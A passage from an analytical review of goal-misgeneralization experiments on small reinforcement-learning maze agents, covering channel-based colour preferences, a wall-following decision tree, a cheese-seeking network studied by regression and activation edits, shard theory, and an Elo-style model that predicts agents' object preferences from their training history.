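For each agent, Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded how often it reached a given object first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average and a random one 96, so a high average suggests that an agent has lost ability. (An agent that solves most mazes quickly but gets stuck in a few can also have a high average, but they rarely saw this.) An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only one object will therefore reach it first in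 about 80% of runs, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

One hundred agents first learned to reach a yellow line, in training runs that differed only in the random seed. When given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, in agreement with the original result. A few had no preference and were just as capable. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. If the agents preferred colour to shape, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference, because neither line is yellow.

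The explanation begins with how the agent receives a picture, which is as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green and no blue. On a black background the yellow line from training therefore appears in the red grid and again in the green grid, and an agent can earn the full reward by looking for it in either one. The training reward doesn't favour one channel over the other. In the tests the choice of channel determines what the agent can detect at all:

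| Objects in the test maze | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem and red line | Gem and line | Gem only |
| Yellow gem and green line | Gem only | Gem and line |
| Yellow gem and blue line | Gem only | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the green channel goes to the gem because it cannot detect the line, and an onlooker concludes that it cares about colour. If the line is green, the agent detects two equally bright objects that differ only in shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesise that such agents then go to the line, presumably because it has the shape they were trained on. The onlooker now concludes that the agent cares about shape, although the agent has followed the same rule in both mazes. An agent that relies on the red channel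 should go to the gem when the line is green.

Most of the first 100 agents chose the gem over the red line, and many chose the green line over the gem, as one would expect if more agents favoured the green channel. Their mazes had textured backgrounds with colours spread unevenly across the channels, so the line may have been easier to pick out in some channels than in others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines then looked much more alike.

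They also tested the hypothesis agent by agent. Given a red line and a green line, the new agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the hypothesis is right, agents that favour the green line over the red one should also favour the yellow gem over the red line, because they can't see red. A regression supported this, with an agent's choice between the two lines accounting for 56% of the variation in how agents choose between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

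The relationship was weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels, so the sampling error in each percentage is under two points and cannot explain much of the remaining 44%. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that could see only green would never have chosen the red line over the gem, so this one may have learned something about both shape and colour, with shape counting for more.

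The channel explanation fits another result less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel, and expected no misgeneralization. They then gave these agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Both are fully bright in the red channel and the line has the familiar shape, so the agents should have gone to the line. About half went to the gem, and the researchers say they do not know why.

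When these agents had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one, some reached the red line in more than 80% of runs. An agent that ignored the second line would reach the red one less often, so these agents seem to have steered around the blue or green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they may have mistaken blue and green lines for walls. The green component of a yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it too, but nobody has tested that.

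So the single-goal reading survives this study better than the phrase "prefers colour to shape" does. "Go to whatever is bright in the green channel, and to a line if there is a choice" is still a short description, and for some agents it covers several tests. It is just not one that a person watching the original experiment would have thought of. (Brown and Young have since found that shape counts for more than colour in mazes of their own.)

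### What only the seed changed

Langosco and colleagues reported that their results were consistent across several seeds. With a red line on textured backgrounds, most of the 100 agents behaved alike. But when the line was green, agents from an identical training procedure went competently to different objects. Checking several seeds under one distribution shift therefore does not establish that the agents learned the same proxy, because different proxies may produce the same behavior in that test.

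To see how much agents can differ, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 of them to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three color channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair. They then searched these 22 numbers per agent for unusual cases.

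Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two did not prefer the white line they were trained on over a yellow line, which suggests that they ignored the blue channel, the only one in which white and yellow differ. Another had no colour preference and did well in every test. Another was drawn to purple lines but did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. One lost much of its ability when the maze contained two white lines, even though it had learned to find white lines.

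These results call for some caution, because anyone who sorts 512 agents by 22 measures will find extremes. Within a test, the strong preferences are unlikely to be luck, since each test used 1,000 levels. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one oddity, an agent with slightly circular colour preferences, as almost certainly a statistical artefact. We also can't tell much from a single case in 512 about how common such agents are. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 90.

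Several of the outliers also mix the two kinds of failure. The agent drawn to purple lines looks purposeful with one pair of objects and helpless with another, so "it goes to purple" describes only part of its behavior. Averaging over all 512 agents would hide this, and so would testing an agent on only one pair.

### A corner-seeker that was following a wall

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes an agent that appears to pursue a proxy but then shows a capability failure. The environment is DistShift, a small room from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, where the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

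The policy in this case was a decision tree, which picks each move by working through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares near the agent, so a person can read its rules directly. In effect, the agent had learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava, but it had no rule for getting around lava that blocked its path. These habits were enough to bring it to the goal in the training room. The tree had no rule for going to the goal or to the top right corner, though someone watching the agent in that room might have inferred either one.

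Marton then placed the goal at random and also varied the position of the lava, and the agent got stuck. Other kinds of policies, which are harder to interpret, behaved the same way. Marton calls this goal misgeneralization, as does *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), an earlier paper with the same case study. But getting stuck is a capability failure under the definitions of Langosco et al. and Shah et al.

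The results probably differ from CoinRun's because the training differed. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires both a proxy and training environments varied enough for the agent to acquire robust abilities. DistShift has the proxy but trains the agent in only one room, whereas the CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels and could cope with obstacles it had never met. After Marton retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, it solved the altered rooms and now contained rules for recognising the goal and stepping into it.

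The test moved the goal and the lava together, and Marton reports no success rates, so it is unclear which change made the agent fail or how often it failed. Moving them separately would have been more informative. Going by the tree, if only the goal had moved, a wall-follower could have taken its usual route to the empty corner, and an observer might well have concluded that it was seeking the corner, like the maze mouse. Moving the lava as well would then have shown that description to be wrong.

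### How few studies cross the changes

A systematic test would cross the features, trying every combination of their values. In CoinRun, three two-way features (coin in place or moved, wall solid or passable, level normal or mirrored) give eight kinds of level. Langosco and colleagues' behavioural tests cover three of them: the ordinary level, the moved coin, and the moved coin with a passable wall. Their comparison of 950 images crosses the stage of the level with the presence of a coin, but it measures the critic's estimates, not the agent's behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew lines and gems in eight colours, making 16 objects, and tested their 512 agents on 11 of the 120 possible pairs.

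Most other work that looks relevant changes one feature at a time or measures something else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses three environments and, in each, separates the intended goal from one proxy, such as a corner of a maze or a dish that normally holds the cheese. One set of tests places the cheese in 122 different positions but keeps the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, so only the cheese's position varies.

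Blüml and colleagues built a far larger set of altered environments, with more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 of these, most of which were meant to make the game easier or leave it about as hard. In one, a chicken has to cross a road where the cars stand still. Every kind of agent did markedly worse over the full set. This is good evidence that the agents relied on features that should not have mattered, but a lower score doesn't show which proxy an agent is pursuing, or whether it is pursuing one.

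*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) varies seven features of a simulated scene, including the positions of the camera and the table, separately and in all 21 pairs. For most pairs, making both changes did not compound the loss of performance. If learned proxies behaved the same way, single-feature tests could largely predict the effects of combined shifts. But these robots learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward, and the study measured how often they succeeded, which can't distinguish a robot pursuing a different goal from one that misses the object.

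The vocabulary for such tests comes from research on performance. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term combinatorial interpolation for tests in which every feature takes a value seen in training but the combination is new. The combined shifts in CoinRun and DistShift depart further from training, because the agents had never seen a coin on a mid-level ledge, a passable wall or displaced lava.

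No published study appears to have taken a reinforcement learning agent with a named proxy, such as "go right", and systematically combined changes to the layout, the objects and the starting position. Computing time can't be the main obstacle. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a graphics processor to train each agent, but testing a trained agent on new levels requires no further training. Researchers would still have to build the altered levels and work out in advance how an agent following each proxy would behave in them. The closest experiment, by Brown and Young, combines four colours with six shapes and offers agents all 276 pairs of the resulting objects, but doesn't vary the kind of maze or the task of reaching an object.

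## One maze agent observed in thousands of mazes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran one of Langosco and colleagues' agents in thousands of random mazes with randomly placed cheese, and looked for a rule that would predict where the agent went. The random generation varied several features together, including the cheese's distance from the agent, its distance from the top right corner, and how winding the path to it was, so nobody had to design the combinations.

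Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen maze agents, varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear. In the original demonstration, the cheese was always in the corner square. Mini and colleagues chose the agent whose cheese had appeared anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. A commenter on the project's first forum report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), pointed out that this agent still had to find the cheese once it reached the right region. Heading to the corner was therefore not quite enough to earn the reward, and training had taught the agent something about cheese as well as the corner.

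### Where the two routes part

The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. The agent starts at the bottom left, and its routes to the cheese and to the top right corner are the same at first. The square where they split is the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and the agent's run doesn't show whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner.

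Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the 5 by 5 training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

This is an odd result for an agent used as an example of goal misgeneralization. The agent went to the cheese instead of the top right corner in about 3,700 of the 5,239 runs. In the remaining 1,500 or so, it sometimes reached neither place.

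A few of the successes may be accidents, since the agent samples each move at random from the network's output probabilities. But the agent was more likely to walk to a given square when that square held cheese than when the maze held none, so the cheese attracts it.

The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of mazes. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), a separate study of the same network, the agent found the cheese in only 40% of 1,000 mazes that measured 15 by 15 squares and had the cheese in the bottom right corner. It hardly ever succeeded in 25 by 25 mazes with the cheese in the same corner.

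### Predicting the choice from distances

Mini and colleagues tried eleven features of each maze as predictors. Ten were distances between landmarks, either along the corridors or in a straight line through the walls. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability *p*, here the probability that the agent reaches the cheese:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, d_{\text{line}}(\text{cheese, corner}) + \beta_2\, d_{\text{path}}(\text{decision square, cheese}) + \beta_3\, d_{\text{line}}(\text{decision square, cheese})$$

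The researchers kept these three features in the final version because their weights had the same sign when the regression was refitted on many different splits of the data. All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to get the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner or farther from the decision square, whether measured by path length or straight-line distance.

In each of ten rounds, Mini and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and predicted the outcomes in the rest. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removes a little over a third of that guess's errors.

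| Features used for the prediction | Runs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the path from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| The six features that beat the 71.4% baseline on their own | 84.1% |

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several context-dependent goals. They reason that if features of the maze predict where the agent goes, the maze determines the choice rather than chance. I agree, but an agent with a single goal could also choose differently in different mazes. Someone who likes two restaurants equally and goes to the nearer one has a single, stable preference, even though distance predicts where they eat.

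### One objective that discounts by distance

Suppose the agent values the cheese at *C* and the corner at *K*, and discounts both by a factor γ for every step it has to walk. At the decision square, the cheese is *a* steps away and the corner *b* steps. The agent should turn towards the cheese if

$$C\gamma^{a} > K\gamma^{b}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad a - b < \frac{\ln (C/K)}{\ln (1/\gamma)}$$

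The right-hand side is the largest number of extra steps that reaching the cheese instead of the corner can justify. With the discount factor used in training, 0.999, cheese worth 1% more than the corner justifies about ten extra steps. Cheese worth twice as much as the corner would justify nearly 700, more than any route in these mazes requires. Distance therefore matters only if the agent values the two places almost equally or discounts more steeply than its training did. Either is possible, and the account is short and makes definite predictions.

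The straight-line distance to the cheese helps predict the agent's behavior even when the regression includes the path length. An agent that cares about discounted reward, as in the textbook picture, should respond to the path length alone in this comparison, because it has to walk around walls to reach the cheese. Turner and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence against that picture. In their words, the agent also responds to "perceptual" distance, although it sees the whole maze at once.

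The effect is small, though. Dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes in 5,239. The two measures of distance to the cheese are also closely correlated (r = 0.89), so their influence is hard to separate. Mini and colleagues write that their conclusions held in a second batch of 10,000 mazes, but a reply beneath the forum report concedes that the straight-line distance failed to help in some regressions on a second batch.

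They also ran the same regression on 13 of Langosco and colleagues' agents, including the main one, using about 550 mazes for each. The agents' training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. For all 13, a longer path to the cheese and a greater distance between the cheese and the corner made success less likely. The weight on straight-line distance to the cheese was zero for three agents and slightly positive for a fourth.

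Even if the effect is real, the agent may have only one objective and a crude sense of distance, which would be a limit on its capability rather than a second goal. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring parts of the image, layer by layer, so tracing a long corridor takes many layers. The agent may therefore judge walking distance partly by how close things look in the image.

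The effect of path length could be an artefact. Turner raised this possibility before the findings came out, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a list of forecasting questions posted under the pen name TurnTrout. If every step carries some risk of a random wrong move, an agent will complete long walks less often, whatever it prefers. Mini and colleagues found evidence against this explanation by comparing two edited mazes. When they lengthened the path to the cheese and held the straight-line distances fixed, the network itself became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

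### Cheese counts for more near the corner

The discounting account explains much less well why the distance between the cheese and the corner is the best of the three predictors. Leaving that distance out lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, but if the cheese has a fixed value, its position relative to the corner should matter only through the lengths of the two walks that start at the decision square.

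Turner and colleagues describe two mazes. In one, the cheese lies near the top right corner, and the agent makes a detour of four squares to get it. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the agent passes up a detour of only two squares. An agent with fixed values should, if anything, do the reverse, because in the second maze the cheese is closer to its path and the corner is probably a longer walk away, which makes the corner less attractive. The researchers picked these mazes as an illustration, but the regressions show the same tendency.

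The three-feature regression leaves out *b*, the walk from the decision square to the corner, so a defender of the single objective could object that it is unfair. The six-feature regression includes *b* indirectly. In a maze without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner runs through the decision square, so its length is *a* + *b*. The six-feature regression includes both *a* and *a* + *b*, and the weight on *a* + *b* is positive. With *a* held fixed, the agent therefore goes to the cheese more often when the walk to the corner is longer, as discounting predicts.

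Turner and colleagues had earlier found a similar positive weight on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, and wrote that it confused them. A commenter suggested the obvious explanation, that a distant corner attracts the agent less. Mini and colleagues are wary of such weights because they change sign when the feature is the only predictor in the regression. Their caution is reasonable, since the predictors are so closely correlated.

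Still, the coefficient on the straight-line distance from cheese to corner stayed negative in all 2,000 refits, even with both walking distances in the regression. So walking distances seem to influence the choice, as the discounting account requires, but the position of the cheese also has an influence that the account cannot explain.

A single objective could still explain the behavior if the agent valued cheese more near the corner. That description is fairly short, but it includes a condition about context that someone added after seeing the data. The condition also matches training, where the agent only ever found cheese near the corner. Two habits, going up and right and approaching cheese in surroundings like those of training, would produce the same pattern without a common scale of value.

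The data are therefore fairly strong evidence against the agent having fixed values for two places. They are weaker evidence for "several goals", because neither the cheese nor the corner explains all of the behaviour. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed the mazes in which the agent went somewhere else as exceptions, but later decided this was a mistake. Before the results came out, Turner had asked readers to divide their confidence between a single objective, several contextually activated goals and something weirder than both, and one reader put 99% on the last.

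### What happens inside the network

The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 whose high values move with the cheese. To see whether the network uses this information, they overwrote the 11 channels with values from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the position of the cheese, so they must carry something else too.

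In another experiment, they raised a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, where real cheese also has less influence.

These experiments confirm that the cheese's location affects the agent's moves. They provide little evidence about whether the agent has one objective or several, because an agent that weighs cheese against the corner also has to know where the cheese is. A commenter on the forum report asked why the channel with the edited number should count as part of a motivation, when it might just hold the agent's belief about the cheese. One of the researchers replied that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. That would be evidence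 for context-bound heuristics, but the researcher gave no measurements.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization* looked closer to the output, at the last convolutional layer, and found that high values in one channel effectively mean "go up". When the cheese is in its training region, a high value almost always coincides with an upward route to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still goes up about 95% of the time when the value is high, but it usually misses the cheese. Setting the channel to zero raised the success rate from 40% to 52% in the mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner.

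The proposed explanation is that many components each push the agent towards either the cheese or the corner, and the final layers follow the stronger push. This mechanism does not need to represent the corner as a destination. Much of the apparent corner-seeking could come from signals that led to the cheese in training but point the wrong way elsewhere.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tests the same network and also changes the layout by removing all the inner walls. With no cheese present, a corner-seeker should head for the top right from everywhere. The agent did so only near the edges and corners of the space, and its moves in the middle had no clear direction. Adding cheese changed the agent's moves near the cheese but hardly affected them farther away. A simple classifier could tell from the activity in most layers whether cheese was present, wherever the agent stood, so the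 network was still registering the distant cheese.

So "the corner", the usual name for this agent's proxy, is not a good description once the walls are gone. However, an empty square is very unlike a training maze, and the agent's aimless moves in the middle may be a capability failure.

### The detour test

Several of these researchers looked for context-dependence because they expected to find it. They work on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. Pope and Turner hold that human values are heuristics tied to particular contexts, and that the same may be true of AI systems trained by reinforcement. *Shard Theory*, an introduction to the idea, retells their example of a baby who gets a reward from drinking juice and comes to value grabbing the pouch, moving around to find it and working out where it might be. A "shard" is one such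 influence on decisions. An agent might have one shard for cheese and another for the top right of the maze.

Udell (2022), in *Team Shard Status Report*, described a plan to test a trained CoinRun agent outside its usual levels to see whether it valued only coins, a few things that had accompanied coins in training, or all of them. Shard theory mostly predicts that the agent would value all of them, and Udell wrote that finding it valued only coins would nearly refute the theory.

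In the test described in a reply beneath the report, the experimenter would place several proxies so that pursuing one takes the agent away from another. The experimenter would then rearrange them so that one is much closer, and watch whether the agent changes course. The agent cares to some degree about each proxy it will leave its path for at some distance, and doesn't value any proxy it never leaves its path for.

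This improves on the usual demonstration, which tests only whether the agent pursues the intended goal or one proxy. The maze study is somewhat like a detour test with two candidates, and it mainly shows that the agent's choice between them depends on the distances. But detours alone can't distinguish shards from a single objective that values several things, because the discounting agent would make detours too.

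The lengths of the agent's detours could rule out fixed values as an explanation of its choices. Under the discounting account, how much farther an agent will walk for one object than for another depends only on the ratio of their values, so the limits have to add up. Suppose an agent will walk at most four steps farther for cheese than for a key, and at most three steps farther for a key than for the corner. It should then walk up to seven steps farther for cheese than for the corner, in any maze. If the limits fail to add up, or change when the whole arrangement moves to another part of the maze, fixed values cannot explain the choices. In Turner and colleagues' pair of mazes, the agent took a detour of four squares but refused one of two squares, which suggests that it would fail this test.

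The shard researchers did not carry out their CoinRun plan, which they had made after overlooking Langosco and colleagues' result. They switched to text adventures because they expected to learn more from them. Udell does report an informal test in the game Minecraft. OpenAI had trained an agent to craft diamond pickaxes, which takes many preparatory steps. When Karolis Ramanauskas gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start, it still began punching trees and making basic tools. The agent seems to value the steps as well as the pickaxe, but its training also gave smaller rewards for those steps, so they were part of the intended goal. Udell adds that the agent is not very bright and may just have been blundering.

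A commenter on the report doubted that such agents can test shard theory. In this view, simple agents are collections of rules of the form "if a, do b", and everyone already expects them to follow rough proxies. A more capable agent would refute the theory if it dropped the proxies it learned early in training and pursued something else. The maze agent has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so the statistics about it don't show whether a more capable agent would do this.

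## Trained agents choosing between unfamiliar objects

Mini and colleagues studied an agent that had to choose between one object and one corner. Brown and Young tested a much wider range of choices. They trained agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects, using every possible pair from a set of 24.

The mazes are grids of 8 by 8 squares, and each square is a wall with probability 0.2, so the layouts are fairly open and an agent usually has several routes to an object. Reaching the training object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of -0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. The agents are small convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights, trained with PPO.

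Twelve agents each trained on a different object, which was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Brown and Young then trained copies of these agents on a further goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects, to produce 96 two-stage agents. For the tests they added green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The four colours and six shapes made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with every pair, or 27,600 episodes per agent, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

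Most of these tests have no right answer. An agent trained to reach a red cross makes no mistake by going to either a blue ring or a green circle. Brown and Young therefore treat goal misgeneralization as part of the broader problem of predicting from an agent's training what it will pursue elsewhere.

### One score per object

Brown and Young first checked whether the choices were coherent. They gave each object a score *V* for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

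$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

This is the Elo formula used for chess ratings, a version of the Bradley–Terry model. With equal scores, the agent is equally likely to pick either object, and if A leads by 200 points, the agent picks it about 76% of the time.

The formula strongly constrains the choices. Suppose an agent picks a cross over a ring 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a ring over a circle 80% of the time. Under the formula, the odds multiply, so the agent must pick the cross over the circle with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If it usually picked the circle instead, its preferences would be cyclic and no set of scores could represent them.

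For each agent, Brown and Young split the 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three, and predicted the choices in the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been the test group. Among held-out pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by at least 10 percentage points, the score differences identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted shares were off by about nine percentage points on average.

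This is good evidence that the agents don't respond to each pair independently. Even when two objects both differ from the training goal in colour and shape, an agent's scores for them still predict its choices in pairings that weren't used to fit the scores. This regularity wasn't guaranteed, since *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) collects cases where the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, including human preferences and matches between about 200 chess programs.

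Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that if preferences are not transitive, the ratings depend on who plays whom. Brown and Young tested every pair equally often, which avoided an uneven schedule. The remaining tenth of the pairs could still include some circular preferences. Part of that tenth must be noise, since 100 episodes leave a standard error of five percentage points on an even split, and more if many episodes end at neither object. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates paired comparisons into a consistent ranking and a cyclic part. Applying that method to these agents would better show how much of the error is circular.

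An agent could make coherent choices without having a goal in any rich sense. It could contain a detector for its training object and move towards whatever activates that detector most strongly. The strength of the response would then act as the object's score, so the choices would be transitive even if the agent never compared outcomes. A forum post about a different maze agent, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, hints at such a mechanism. It reports that the same channels in the network respond to different objects at different strengths. Whether a detector or a represented goal produces the ranking matters little for predicting behaviour, as long as the ranking holds.

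Many of the ranked objects also attracted the agents only weakly. Brown and Young included "reached neither" as a competitor and set its score to zero, and the average score of the objects was negative. An agent was thus more likely to run out of time than to go to a typical object. When it ranks two such objects, it may be choosing between things it mostly ignores, whereas the CoinRun agent capably pursued a proxy.

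### A stable ranking and variable choices

Mini and colleagues found that distances influenced whether their agent went to the cheese. This is compatible with one fixed score per object, because Brown and Young placed the objects at random and added up the results over 100 episodes.

An agent could do well on the coherence test even if nobody could tell which object it would take in a given maze without measuring the distances. For example, a hypothetical agent choosing between a cross and a ring might go to the cross unless it is more than three steps farther away. Between a ring and a circle, it goes to the ring unless it is more than two steps farther away, and between a cross and a circle, it goes to the cross unless it is more than five steps farther away. If the difference in distance is equally likely to be any whole number from −6 to 6, the agent picks the cross over the ring in 10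 of 13 cases (77%), the ring over the circle in 9 of 13 (69%) and the cross over the circle in 12 of 13 (92%). The Elo formula, applied to the first two figures, predicts 88% for the third.

The invented agent has fixed values, since its limits add up (three plus two is five), but an agent without fixed values could do equally well. If it valued crosses more in one part of the maze than in another, as the cheese-seeking agent seems to value cheese more near the corner, random placement would average that out too. Even the cheese could have an Elo score. The agent reached it in 71.4% of the mazes, which corresponds to a lead of about 160 points over all other outcomes combined. That score is correct on average but doesn't identify which mazes make up the other 28.6%.

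Distance probably has a large effect on which object Brown and Young's agents choose. In training, each extra step carried a penalty of a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal, and the discount factor was 0.95. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no step penalty and discounted future reward far less. An agent that always went to the nearer object would split every pair about evenly, and most of its pairs would be excluded from the accuracy figure as near-ties. The 89.73% therefore describes the pairs in which the objects themselves made a clear difference. Fitting the scores separately for episodes grouped by distance would test whether the ranking also holds in particular situations.

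Only the objects change here, so even an agent that always ranks the coloured shapes the same way might behave differently in long corridors or in a game where it has to collect several things.

### Features that carry over from training

Brown and Young averaged the scores over all objects that share a feature, such as all red objects or all crosses, to see what the scores depend on. Among agents with one training goal, shape usually affected the scores more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls are also black.

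The averages hide large differences between agents. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The two agents favored different features even though they had the same network design, training method and task. Brown and Young also report "feature confusion", in which training on one feature raises or lowers an agent's score for another.

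Agents often kept values from the first training stage after the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, though neither had earned any reward in the second stage. Brown and Young found the same pattern when they compared two-stage agents with others whose training differed only in the feature in question. Someone who knew only the latest training goal would therefore have missed much of what these agents pursue.

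Earlier training could also weaken what an agent learned later. When an agent trained on a red diamond then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This happened across the two-stage agents whenever their goals shared a feature. In those cases, agents also often valued crosses much less if the cross was in the second goal rather than the first. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals had no features in common.

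This is probably because an agent that already goes to red things has little left to learn when the new goal is red. In some training curves, reward did not drop when the goal changed, because the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features.

### Predicting values from the training history

Brown and Young turned this idea into latent policy gradients, a model that predicts an agent's preferences using only its list of training goals. The model replaces the network's millions of weights with ten numbers, the latent variables **w**, and simulates how training would change them.

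A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for every other feature. The object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}$$

where *S*, the saliency matrix, sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. With two objects, the odds between them depend on the difference in their values, as in the coherence test.

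The simulated training raises the probability of reaching the goal and adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number τ. As a result, **w** changes in proportion to

$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))\,S^{T}\phi$$

The first factor shrinks to zero when *v* reaches 1/τ, so training stops there. Without the bonus, the value would keep rising for ever. Since every update points in the same direction, $S^{T}\phi$, one can skip the simulation and calculate where it ends up:

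$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^{2}}\; S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is how far the goal's current value lies below the target 1/τ. The formula is a projection that moves **w** to the nearest point where the goal has its target value. Each further training stage is another projection that starts where the last one ended. The formula applies to training without distractors and assumes that each stage runs to completion.

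A simple case shows how old values hinder new ones. Suppose *S* is the identity matrix, so the agent learns all features equally fast and there is no spillover. Suppose also that all values start at zero and the target is 4, at which the agent reaches a lone goal about 98% of the time. The formula then divides the shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape.

Training on a red cross starts with a shortfall of 4, so red and cross gain 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, it is already worth 2 because it is red, so the shortfall is only 2, and red and diamond gain 1 each. This leaves red at 3 and diamond at 1, while cross stays at 2 because the new goal isn't a cross. An agent trained only on the red diamond would have red and diamond at 2 each.

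| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of a red cross | Value of a red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The earlier training halved the value of the diamond shape, increased the value of red, and left the value of the cross unchanged. The last two columns show that an agent that has just finished training on red diamonds would still choose a red cross over a red diamond about 73% of the time. Each of its training mazes contained only one object, so preferring crosses never reduced its reward.

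If the goals share no feature, such as a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end up at 2 whichever goal comes first. This matches the weak order effects that Brown and Young observed for such goals. They point out that the model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner theory of animal conditioning, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

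The real agents learn some features faster than others, so Brown and Young fitted *S* to the data. Among the features used in training goals, cross had the greatest strength (8.9), followed by ring and plus (both 6.1), blue (4.8), red (4.5), diamond (3.5) and black (1.6). The projection formula, with the fitted matrix and values that start at zero, assigns about two-thirds of a red cross's value to its shape and 56% of a red diamond's value to its colour. The same rule therefore accounts for both agents that seemed to follow opposite proxies.

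### How well the predictions fit

Brown and Young trained 190 more agents in a maze with distractor objects, which had no effect on the reward. They fitted one set of 57 parameters to all 298 agents and measured the mismatch between predicted and observed outcomes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Basis of the prediction | Mismatch |
|---|---|
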